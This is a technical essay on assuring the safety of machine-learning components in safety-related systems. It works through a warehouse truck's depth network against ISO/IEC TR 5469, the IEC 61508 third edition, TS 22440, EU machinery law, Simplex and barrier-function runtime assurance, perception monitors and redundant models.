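A simulator can leave out the hours in which nothing happens. The network's budget corresponds to 100 million clean encounters. If each takes ten seconds to simulate, 1,000 computers can finish them in under two weeks. But the network may respond differently to real people than to simulated ones, so the team has to compare its responses in simulation with those in a sample of real encounters.

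Random simulation still spends most of its time on easy cases. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 has annexes on sampling scenarios and on reducing the amount of validation testing. One established technique, importance sampling, simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for it. Each simulated encounter xᵢ gets a weight, its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation:

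estimated miss probability = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · mᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 if the network missed the person and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one worker in 10,000 wears a dark jacket, and the team simulates 10,000 encounters with dark jackets and 10,000 without. The weight for dark jackets is their real frequency divided by their simulated frequency, 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the network misses 40 workers in dark jackets and nobody else, the estimated probability of a miss is 40 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or 4 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.5 million encounters, on average, to produce one miss. If winter makes dark jackets a hundred times more common, the team can raise the estimate to 4 × 10⁻⁵ without running new simulations.

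Without the weights, results from a deliberately difficult test set can't be used as a failure rate. Hawkins's verification data for the stop-sign detector include extra images with extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. Testing on them is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the detector's error rate will probably be higher than on the road.

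Importance sampling also depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. In the truck's simulation, the network missed no one in 10,000 encounters without dark jackets, but this only shows that the miss probability for people not wearing them is below 3 × 10⁻⁴. That upper bound is 750 times the team's estimate from the dark jackets and 10,000 times the network's budget.

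## How the standards sort AI by role and by how far it can be assured

Engineers can't yet show that a network like the truck's is reliable enough for SIL 2, either by following the prescribed methods or by testing it for long enough. TR 5469 helps them decide how much evidence an AI component needs and whether anyone knows how to produce it. It assigns the component a usage level based on its role and a technology class based on how far engineers can assure it, then combines the two in a grid.

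TR 5469 presents this scheme as an example and sets no requirements. But Ladkin points out that courts and other outsiders treat even purely informative IEC documents as guidance on how the profession thinks things should be. If the truck's builder ignored the grid, it might have to explain why in court after an accident.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The usage levels run from AI that can make decisions within the safety-related system to AI that cannot affect it:

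| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system but cannot make automated decisions, as in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automated decisions possible |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
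| D | Stands outside the safety function and cannot affect it, thanks to segregation |

The technology classes sort AI by the methods available to assure its safety. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

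Using machine learning does not by itself rule out Class I. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 allows existing standards to be applied to a learned model if people can analyse and verify its parameters after training. Suppose the warehouse team measures 500 stops and fits a single parameter, the truck's braking deceleration, which comes out at 1.02 metres per second squared. An engineer can compare this with the brake's data sheet, lower it to 0.9 to be safe, and write the value into the specification. Nobody can check and adjust the depth network's 25 million parameters this way. Whether people can verify a model depends on its size as well as its type. TR 5469 observes that even decision trees, which engineers usually consider explainable, soon become too complex to understand in real applications.

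TR 5469 gives levels A1 to C the same entries in its grid, so they can share a row here:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards are enough | Existing standards plus extra requirements suited to the level | No sufficient methods known | Not allowed |
| D | Existing standards are enough | Existing standards are enough | Existing standards are enough | Possible |

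Developers have to assemble the extra requirements for Class II for each usage level from existing standards and the research that TR 5469 reviews, because the grid doesn't list them.

The limit on learning comes from footnotes to the grid. TR 5469's discussion of automation is less strict, calling only for very careful consideration before a system that adapts in operation is used at levels A to C. The footnotes give the better rule for the truck's protective stop, because every change to the network would undermine its earlier tests.

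### The truck, part by part

The table below classifies the truck's parts. The dirty-lens detector, the coding assistant, the scene generator and the stock counter are invented additions, and the route planner is assumed to use a trained model.

| Part | Usage level | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Distance check and motor relay | No AI | None |
| Library that does the depth network's arithmetic | A1 | I |
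| Trained depth network | A1 | II |
| Network that reports a dirty lens | A2 | II |
| Assistant that drafts code for the distance check | B1 | II, if people check its output |
| Program that suggests scenes for testing | B2 | II |
| Route planner | C | II |
| Network that counts stock, on a separate computer | D | Any |

The depth network appears in two rows because TR 5469 classifies each element of an AI component separately. Reviewers can examine the library like any other C++ code, but that isn't enough for the trained model.

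A1 is the more sensible classification for the depth network, because an overestimated distance prevents the stop as surely as a wrong decision would, and no person checks the distance before it is used. A developer might argue for A2 because the network only measures distances and ordinary code decides whether to stop. The dirty-lens detector is a clearer case of A2, though TR 5469 notes that the assessment of a diagnostic can change with its importance. If nothing else protects people when the lens is dirty, failing to detect the dirt disables the protective stop.

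The boundary between C and D is harder to draw. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety function has to act. Suppose the truck normally meets six people an hour, and a new route planner saves time by sending it through the packing area, where it meets thirty. To stay within its limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the depth network could miss at most a fraction 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the people on the old routes, but 6 × 10⁻⁹ of those on the new ones. The planner has made the safety requirement five times stricter, even though it sends no signals to the safety system. Running the planner on a separate computer would not move it to level D, because the effect comes from where the truck drives.

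*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) places an AI system at level D. The system predicts how hydrogen will spread, to make operators more aware of the situation, while an independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic carries out the safety function. The paper notes that level D also allows online updating. However, the forecasts can change how often the shutdown has to act, because an operator may wait after a reassuring forecast or act early after an alarming one. That points to level C, at which the model could not learn in operation. TR 5469 permits either level for systems that help a human supervisor foresee the outcome of a decision, so the paper's choice is defensible.

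At levels B1 and B2, the AI is a development tool and never goes into the truck. Part 4 of the 2010 standard sorts development tools by the harm they can do. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, generates nothing that contributes to the finished program. A T2 tool, such as a test generator, can fail to reveal a fault but cannot introduce one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, contributes to the program and can put a fault into it. The program that suggests test scenes would therefore be T2, and the coding assistant T3. An assistant that can answer the same request differently each time is much harder to assess than a compiler, but its output here is a few dozen lines of ordinary code, which reviewers can read and test. The program that trains the depth network would also be T3, but reviewers cannot check its output by reading it. IEC's 2025 draft of part 4 calls a check of a tool's output "direct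 verification" if it relies on no other software tool. According to IEC's table of contents, the draft of part 3 classifies tools in the context of their use, so the same language model could need much more scrutiny in one project than in another.

### The three-stage principle

For AI that existing standards don't fully cover, TR 5469 divides building and running a model into three stages. In data acquisition, developers collect the inputs. In knowledge induction, they combine data with human knowledge, mainly through training. In processing, the finished model computes its outputs. These stages supplement the safety lifecycle with a data perspective, which the lifecycle for conventional software lacks.

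For each stage, developers choose desirable properties, break each property down into topics, select methods for those topics, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. TR 5469 suggests properties such as the level of automation, explainability, the complexity of the environment, resistance to malicious inputs and the maturity of the technology, but leaves the choice to each project. An invented example for the depth network might look like this:

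| Stage | Property | Topic | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Coverage of the environment | Dark clothing in dim light | Count images for each combination of jacket and lamp | At least 300 images of 20 different people for each |
| Knowledge induction | Robustness | Differences between training runs | Train ten networks with different seeds | The worst one misses at most 1 of 3,000 people in tests |
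| Processing | Safe response to unfamiliar inputs | Sunlight dazzling the camera | Compare brightness with the range in the training data | Truck receives a stop signal within 200 milliseconds |

The developer then has to fit these criteria into an argument that the risk is acceptable, for example in an assurance case (also called a safety case). The argument has to agree with rules for tolerable risk that apply to any technology. One is ALARP, which requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another is GAMAB (from the French for "overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. For the truck, that might mean causing no more injuries than the forklifts it replaces.

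The method makes a team state its criteria in a form that an assessor can check, but it doesn't supply the numbers. At six encounters an hour, the network's budget allows it to miss roughly one person in 33 million. Nobody can calculate from 300 images of each combination that it will miss fewer than that, and the criterion for training runs is also far from that figure. The developer has to connect these criteria to the target in the overall argument, and TR 5469 gives little help with this.

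### Assigning Class II before the evidence exists

By definition, an AI component belongs to Class II only if developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. The grid then calls for an appropriate set of such methods. Read literally, this is circular, because a team has to know that sufficient methods exist before it can put its network in Class II, but it is supposed to look for them only after the network is in that class.

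The class also depends on how much risk reduction the function needs. Suppose the depth network serves a second function, which slows the truck when someone is within five metres and needs only SIL 1. Twenty trucks could rule out a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95% confidence after three years without a failure. For the protective stop, the same fleet would need 167 years. If the team relied on such trials, the same network could be Class II for the slowdown and Class III for the stop. TR 5469 acknowledges that the effectiveness of the extra methods varies between applications and usage levels, so it is misleading to give a technology's class without naming the function it serves.

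A team can avoid circular reasoning by treating Class II as a claim it still has to prove. Before training, it writes down its methods and acceptance criteria and asks an independent assessor whether a network that met all of them would be safe enough. If the assessor agrees, the team can provisionally assign Class II. If the network later fails a criterion, the team has to improve the network or withdraw the claim. Otherwise, the team could relax its criteria until the network passed, then cite the pass as proof that sufficient methods exist.

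The assessor's answer would still be a judgement. Ordinary safety software depends on judgement too, and the draft third edition of IEC 61508-1 keeps the convention that meeting all the requirements counts as meeting the numerical target. But assessors have seen many ordinary programs built to those requirements and know roughly how well they work, while they have hardly any such experience with neural networks.

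The table of the truck's parts puts its depth network in Class II. This is hard to justify if the network alone has to achieve 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. It is easier to justify if an independent device also detects people, because the network's own target can then be less strict.

### Ladkin's objections

Ladkin tests TR 5469's description of AI against adaptive control, in which a neural network adjusts the commands that steer a machine. One example is NASA's NF-15B, a modified fighter from the early 2000s. Its adaptive system was meant to let the pilot keep flying with normal control inputs after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces, for instance through battle damage.

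In the passage that Ladkin quotes, AI consists of a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that draws information from it. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle and the algorithm to a conventional program that queries it. An adaptive controller, however, contains the AI itself, receives a fixed set of information without asking for it, and sends commands to the actuators instead of making predictions. Ladkin mainly objects to the statement that the algorithm usually contains little knowledge of the application's goals, because an adaptive controller contains all of that knowledge. Ladkin also rejects the claim that the algorithm plays no functional safety role, because a wrong command from a controller can directly cause harm.

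The published text is different. Clause 8.1.2 moves the knowledge from the model to its parameters and gives the word "algorithm" another job:

| | Passage quoted by Ladkin | Published clause 8.1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What holds the knowledge | Model | Parameters |
| What computes the output | Algorithm | Model |
| What the algorithm does | Draws information from the model | Generates the parameters during training |
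| What safety depends on | Algorithm must be correct but has no safety role of its own | Both the model and its parameters |

Ladkin cites the 2024 edition but places one of the quotations in section 7.2, which in that edition describes the three-stage principle. A September 2023 draft already has "Algorithms and models" at 8.1.2, so the quotations probably come from a draft older than that one.

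The objections about knowledge and the safety role no longer apply, because a neural controller also has parameters that hold its knowledge, and under the published text, safety depends on them. The objection about commands is also weak, because TR 5469 mentions prediction only as an example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges. A network with fixed parameters that computes a rudder angle fits the published description.

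Ladkin's point about feedback still applies to the published edition. According to a note in that edition, its diagram of the three stages leaves out the feedback loops of AI systems that are tightly bound into decisions or that change the real-world situation. Controllers fit both descriptions. If a controller also keeps learning in flight, the grid's footnote excludes it from levels A1 to C. TR 5469 therefore offers developers of adaptive controllers little guidance beyond a warning.

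TR 5469 still uses some terms loosely. It doesn't define "algorithm", and it defines "AI model" as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, process or data, which would also cover a map of the warehouse. The meaning of "model" also shifts between clauses. Clause 8.1.2 separates the model from its parameters and states that existing standards can often handle the model's implementation, while under clause 6.2 deep learning models are expected to fall into Class II or III. Both statements are reasonable if "model" means the bare network structure in clause 8.1.2 and the trained network in clause 6.2. A developer who missed the difference could wrongly apply Class I methods to a trained network.

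Ladkin suggests describing models by their precision, accuracy and traceability. A model is precise if the questions it is used to answer have definite answers in the real world, accurate if its outputs match those answers, and traceable if it can produce the reasoning behind its outputs. By this definition the truck's network is fairly precise, because the distance to a trouser leg has a definite value, although Ladkin regards deep networks as a way of building vague models. A network that had to determine what counts as a person would be vaguer. The truck's problems are with accuracy and traceability, which Ladkin's terms identify more directly than a class number does.

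### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition would bring the technology classes into IEC 61508 as "software technology classes". IEC closed the votes on parts 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 on 13 November 2026 but still lists all five parts as in development, so the 2010 edition remains the published one. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecasts the new edition for early 2027. That forecast may be out of date, because the same page dates the committee draft for vote to early 2026, about a year after IEC circulated it.

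The scope of part 1 in IEC's 2025 draft includes Class I software without further conditions. It includes Class II only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, and it doesn't include Class III. The circularity of Class II therefore matters in practice, because a team's own classification could decide whether the standard covers its network.

A note in the same draft allows developers to apply the SIL concept to hardware that runs software of any class, even Class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer for neural networks. The buyer would know that the computer calculates reliably, but not whether the network recognises a crouching worker.

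The 2025 draft of part 3, on software, is less clear. A sentence in IEC's scope text applies the document to Class I and then names Classes II and III without a verb, so readers can't tell whether the document applies to them. The drafts also give different clause numbers for the class definitions in part 4. Part 1 refers to clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 and part 3 to clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16, but clause 3.2.17 in the draft of part 4 defines direct verification. IEC had time to correct these errors before it registered the final draft of part 3 in June 2026.

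IEC's summary of the final draft of part 3 lists ten significant changes, including new requirements for regression testing and support tools, but none concerning AI. One item mentions guidance on "data driven systems". The corresponding annex in the 2025 draft covers systems that engineers configure with application data, such as a controller set up for a particular plant, rather than machine learning. The third edition therefore appears to add no techniques for the truck's depth network and to leave that task to TS 22440.

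### ISO/IEC TS 22440

TS 22440 is the planned successor to TR 5469. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can set requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the project exists because current cross-industry safety standards don't comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The car industry had already drawn on TR 5469 for its own document, ISO/PAS 8800.

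TS 22440 began as a single document and now has three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples of application. A joint working group is writing it, with AI experts from one committee and functional safety experts from another. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI that helps to design, develop or verify safety functions. According to the German standards institute DIN, developers are meant to use its requirements together with the applicable functional safety standards, so a truck builder would need TS 22440 and either IEC 61508 or its machinery counterpart.

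The comment period for the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. In October 2026, the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as a committee draft under development. IEC 61508's third edition could therefore appear before the document it relies on for Class II. The truck's builder would then have a standard that covers the depth network only in combination with unpublished requirements.

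### European machinery law

In the European Union, the builder will also have to comply with the Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and applies from January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The same rule covers such systems when they are built into a machine. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only components that keep learning in use, which would exclude the truck's fixed network, or it could cover any component whose behaviour comes from training, which would include it. The recitals give some support to the broader reading, because they justify the independent check partly by such systems' dependence on data and their opacity, and fixing the parameters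 removes neither. A builder who relies on the narrower reading risks having to withdraw trucks already in use.

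## Monitors, backup controllers and redundant models

The truck's builder can avoid much of this uncertainty about standards and law by giving the depth network less responsibility. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 favors an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on a better model. A conventional safety function can override the AI, a monitor can switch to a simple backup, a limiter can restrict the AI's commands, or several models can check each other.

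### Overriding the AI with a conventional function

Suppose the builder mounts a certified laser scanner on the front of the truck. The scanner sweeps a beam across the area ahead, measures the distance to whatever reflects it, and opens the motor relay if anything is too close. An AI controller still drives the truck and may use the depth network to steer around people, but its commands have no effect once the relay is open.

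According to Morikawa and Matsubara, engineers have to find and remove causes that could disable both the scanner and the AI, and failures that could spread from one to the other. The scanner then takes over the SIL originally assigned to the AI component, which no longer counts as safety-related. The truck's scanner, its logic and the relay must therefore reach SIL 2. If the network misjudges the worker in the dark jacket, the truck stops abruptly instead of steering around them. The team can retrain the network without repeating the protective-stop trials. However, the AI controller stays at usage level C because its driving affects how often the scanner has to act.

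A single shared signal can undermine this independence. Suppose the scanner monitors a shorter stretch of floor when the truck moves slowly. If the AI controller supplies the speed and reports 0.5 metres per second instead of 2, the scanner will allow about 0.2 metres for a stop that needs 2.4 metres. A separate safety-rated speed sensor avoids this problem.

A typical scanner measures in a single horizontal plane near the floor, so it can miss an arm that reaches into the aisle at chest height. It detects objects without recognising them, so the truck stops for pallets as well as people. In an open aisle this is an advantage, because nobody has to define what a person looks like.

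### Switching to a simple backup

Cutting the power makes a truck safe, but an aircraft needs a backup that keeps it flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

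The same design that guarded against a human pilot's failure can also guard against a neural network's. Engineers call one version the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller, a simpler high-assurance controller, and a decision module that switches between them. The backup can be less capable than the AI. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it only has to be a sufficiently simple and verified way of keeping the system safe.

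*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) points out that the hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup controller. The decision module has to switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose the module checks the truck every 0.1 seconds, and the backup only applies the brakes. At 2 metres per second, the truck needs 2.4 metres to stop. If the AI controller commands a constant speed, the truck will cover another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the module has to switch unless at least 2.6 metres are free. If the AI controller commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the truck needs about 2.8 metres.

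The design also needs a rule for what happens after the switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional version, the backup stays in control permanently. The truck would then stand in the aisle until someone restarted it. Later versions return control to the AI once the situation is safe, which lets the truck go back to work but gives engineers a second switching rule to verify.

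Some machines have no backup simple enough to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands. The proof covers the decisions only if the checks start from correct positions. If the truck's decision module received a distance of 3.5 metres for a worker standing 1.5 metres away, it would leave the AI in control.

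### Limiting commands to a safe set

A Simplex controller has full freedom until the backup takes over, whereas a limiter corrects each command as little as possible. To do this, the limiter needs to know which situations are still safe. The safe set contains only the situations from which the machine can still avoid the accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but it is outside the safe set because nothing can stop it from doing so.

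For a truck driving straight at a stationary person, let d be the distance, v the speed and a the strongest braking, 1 metre per second squared. If there is no delay, the distance left over after a full stop is

h = d − v²/(2a)

The truck is in the safe set as long as h is zero or more. To keep it there, the limiter enforces the condition

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The spare distance can shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. A function h for which some available command always satisfies this condition is called a control barrier function. If u is the truck's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/a, and the condition becomes

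u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

While h is at least zero, the right-hand side is never below −a, so the brakes can always comply. With γ at 1 per second and a speed of 2 metres per second, the limits are:

| Distance to person | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| 5 m | 3 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| 4 m | 2 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 3 m | 1 m | −0.5 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 m | −1.0 m/s² (full braking) |

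If the AI controller commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared at a distance of 5 metres, the limiter reduces this to 0.5. If the controller commands a constant speed, the command passes through unchanged. The guarantee holds for any controller, so engineers don't have to verify the limiter again when they replace the AI. Hobbs and colleagues still regard such a mechanism as additional protection, not as a substitute for some confidence in the controller itself.

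The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the formula. On a wet floor, the brakes might achieve 0.8 metres per second squared instead of 1. A truck that started full braking 2 metres from a person would hit them at about 0.9 metres per second. A wrong distance is worse. At 1 metre per second with a worker 1.5 metres away, the limiter should forbid any acceleration, but if the depth network outputs 3.5 metres, it permits 2 metres per second squared.

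Engineers can allow for weak brakes by assuming a lower value of a, but this makes the truck slower. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI component so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. TR 5469 also describes the safe sets from barrier functions as typically conservative.

### When only the network can recognise the hazard

Overriding, switching and limiting all work well on the truck if the laser scanner supplies the distance. But if the truck has to pick up pallets, it must drive right up to them, so the builder can't let the scanner stop it for every object ahead. Only the network can then distinguish a worker crouching in front of a pallet from the pallet itself.

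Ordinary code can still catch some of the network's errors. If the network's estimate of a worker's distance jumps from 1.6 to 3.5 metres between two frames, the worker would have to be moving at an impossible 19 metres per second, so the code can stop the truck. If the network is wrong from the start and outputs 3.7, 3.6 and 3.5 metres, the values look like a normal approach and pass the check.

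No conventional monitor can catch every such error. To detect every case in which the network overlooks a person, a monitor would itself have to recognise people in images. If engineers could write and verify such a monitor by conventional methods, they could use it instead of the network.

The builder may be able to change the task instead. The truck could creep the last metre at 0.1 metres per second behind a pressure-sensitive bumper, which would need to compress by only 2.5 centimetres while the truck stopped. Loading would take longer, but the safety function would no longer depend on recognising anyone.

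### Detecting unfamiliar and uncertain inputs

If the builder does need the network, a monitor can check for signs that the network's output may be wrong. One such monitor, an out-of-distribution detector, measures how much an image differs from the training data. A common method is to store the network's internal values for the training images, compare each new image's values with the nearest stored ones, and raise an alarm if the difference is large.

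An uncertainty estimate measures how well the data support an answer. The network's own confidence score is a poor guide because, as Mohseni and colleagues explain, neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. Another method runs the network many times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time. If the estimated distances to one worker range from 1.4 to 3.6 metres, the truck should stop. If they are all close to 3.5 metres, the monitor detects no problem, even if the worker is 1.5 metres away. The method is also slow. Mohseni and colleagues cite a steering network that needed 128 runs per image, which would mean 1,280 runs per second at the truck's ten frames per second.

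Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested how well monitors catch missed people. They used a standard object detector on 2,693 everyday photographs with 10,777 labelled people. Each monitor rejected images that it classed as unsafe, at a setting meant to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. They then measured how many people the detector had found in the images that the monitor accepted:

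| Monitor | People found in accepted images |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Three out-of-distribution detectors | 65.1% to 65.5% |
| Monitor trained on the detector's failures | 84.5% |

The out-of-distribution detectors hardly helped, because they flag unusual images and the person detector also misses people in ordinary ones. The trained monitor compares the person detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose image network, and was trained on examples where the person detector had missed someone. It worked much better, but the person detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted.

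Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the monitors on unfamiliar kinds of image without adjusting the settings. With the trained monitor, the detector found 71.4% of people in accepted images with rain, snow or fog, but only 34.2% on average across six kinds of image. Most of the other kinds were drawings, paintings and the like, which matter little in a warehouse. The low average is still a concern because the monitor accepted many images in which the detector failed, and monitors are most needed for unfamiliar images.

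At 36,000 frames an hour, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. To limit them to one per eight-hour shift, the rate would have to fall to about 3.5 per million frames. A monitor tuned to that rate would probably catch far fewer real errors.

The truck could instead stop only after five alarms in a row. If false alarms in successive frames were independent, this would cause one unnecessary stop about every 89 hours. But false alarms, like missed people, probably persist from one frame to the next. Zimmermann and colleagues used separate photographs, so their data can't show whether false alarms persist. Waiting for five frames also takes half a second, leaving less time to brake.

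A better way to reduce false alarms is to ignore errors that don't matter. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracking software loses an object after nine consecutive missed detections. After five more missed detections, the car crashes into a stopped car. A monitor for that car doesn't need to react to a single missed frame. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) proposes a monitor that raises an alarm only when an error puts the vehicle's planned motion at significant risk. On the truck, it would ignore a doubtful distance estimate in an aisle the truck is about to leave. This makes alarms rarer, but it doesn't protect a person whom both the network and the monitor miss.

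### Combining several models

A builder can also install several networks and combine their outputs. For a protective stop, the safest rule is to stop if any of them detects a person too close. If two networks each miss 1% of people independently, both will miss the same person in 0.01% of cases. With three such networks and a majority vote, the system misses a person when at least two networks do, which happens in about 0.03% of cases. However, the majority vote prevents unnecessary stops when only one network raises a false alarm.

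If the two networks share a tenth of their misses, perhaps because neither reliably detects people in dark jackets, both miss 0.1% of people for that shared reason. Each misses a further 0.9% independently, and those misses coincide in 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, of cases. Together, the pair misses about 0.108% of people, or 108 in 100,000, instead of the 10 expected if all misses were independent. The β-factor model for hardware uses the same arithmetic, but the shared fraction can be much larger for neural networks.

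### How often programs and models fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter compares the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on the same million random inputs.

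The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on all of them, although two independent programs would probably never have failed together.

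The shared failures didn't come from copying or from an unclear specification. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases at limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They caution that their result concerns one small program, and that redundancy may still help, but less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

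Programs written by AI show the same pattern. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain they would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When a single model had written all the programs in a group, that share fell below 30%.

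Language models also share errors when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one public leaderboard and 60% on another. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. The amount of shared error depends greatly on which models are combined. On a set of difficult science questions, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that agreement on wrong answers ranged from 0.465 for one pair of models to 0.021 for another.

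Image networks are closer to the truck's case. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation ρ between the errors of two networks, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same images. If each network misses a share p of people, both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p)

For two networks that each miss 1%, this gives:

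| Correlation ρ | Missed by both | Improvement over one network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 50-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.26% | 4-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 1.7-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.70% | 1.4-fold |

In experiments with handwritten letters and small photographs, two networks trained on the same data had a correlation of just over 0.7, which is so high that a second network is hardly worth the computing power. Using a different architecture or different starting values made almost no difference to the correlation.

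### Different data and different sensors

Supporters of redundancy can reply that a sensible builder wouldn't use two such similar networks. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends two redundant, independent sensing channels, so that if each fails with probability p, both fail with probability p². *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of two detection algorithms that use different cameras and each find 85% of vehicles. If test results show that the algorithms are independent, the two together miss about 2%. The paper recommends more care when the algorithms share the same input.

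The evidence partly supports this reply. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, training the networks on separate data reduced the correlation to 0.58 for letters and about 0.65 for photographs. Showing each network a digit from a different angle reduced it to about 0.25. Training networks specifically to make different errors reduced it to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

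Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, likewise found that two convolutional networks, a type of model common for images, had errors that correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. However, the models were trained on only 2,000 images and were not optimised for accuracy, so the result may not apply to good detectors.

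Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used images from a driving simulator and counted the objects that every version got wrong, including false detections:

| Versions | Different models, one camera | One model, different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

Adding a second model helped about as much as adding four cameras. The added cameras were all within 0.6 metres of the central one, so more varied positions might have helped more. Two versions from the same model family shared errors on 15.6% of objects, compared with 7.1% for the best pair of unlike models. Adding more models also increased disagreement. With five, some were right and others wrong on about a third of the objects, so stopping the truck at every disagreement would be impractical.

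None of these experiments combined cameras with laser scanners or radar, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their results don't apply directly to such combinations. Physically different sensors should share fewer errors, since a shadow that disrupts camera detection has little effect on a laser scanner. But they still share some. A dark jacket reflects less light to both, and a stack of pallets hides a worker from every sensor on the truck.

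TR 5469 suggests using different development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors for redundant models. On the available evidence, the builder should first vary the data, the sensors and the type of model. TR 5469 also suggests demonstrating by simulation that redundant networks have no common cause failures, but that would be very difficult at the truck's target.

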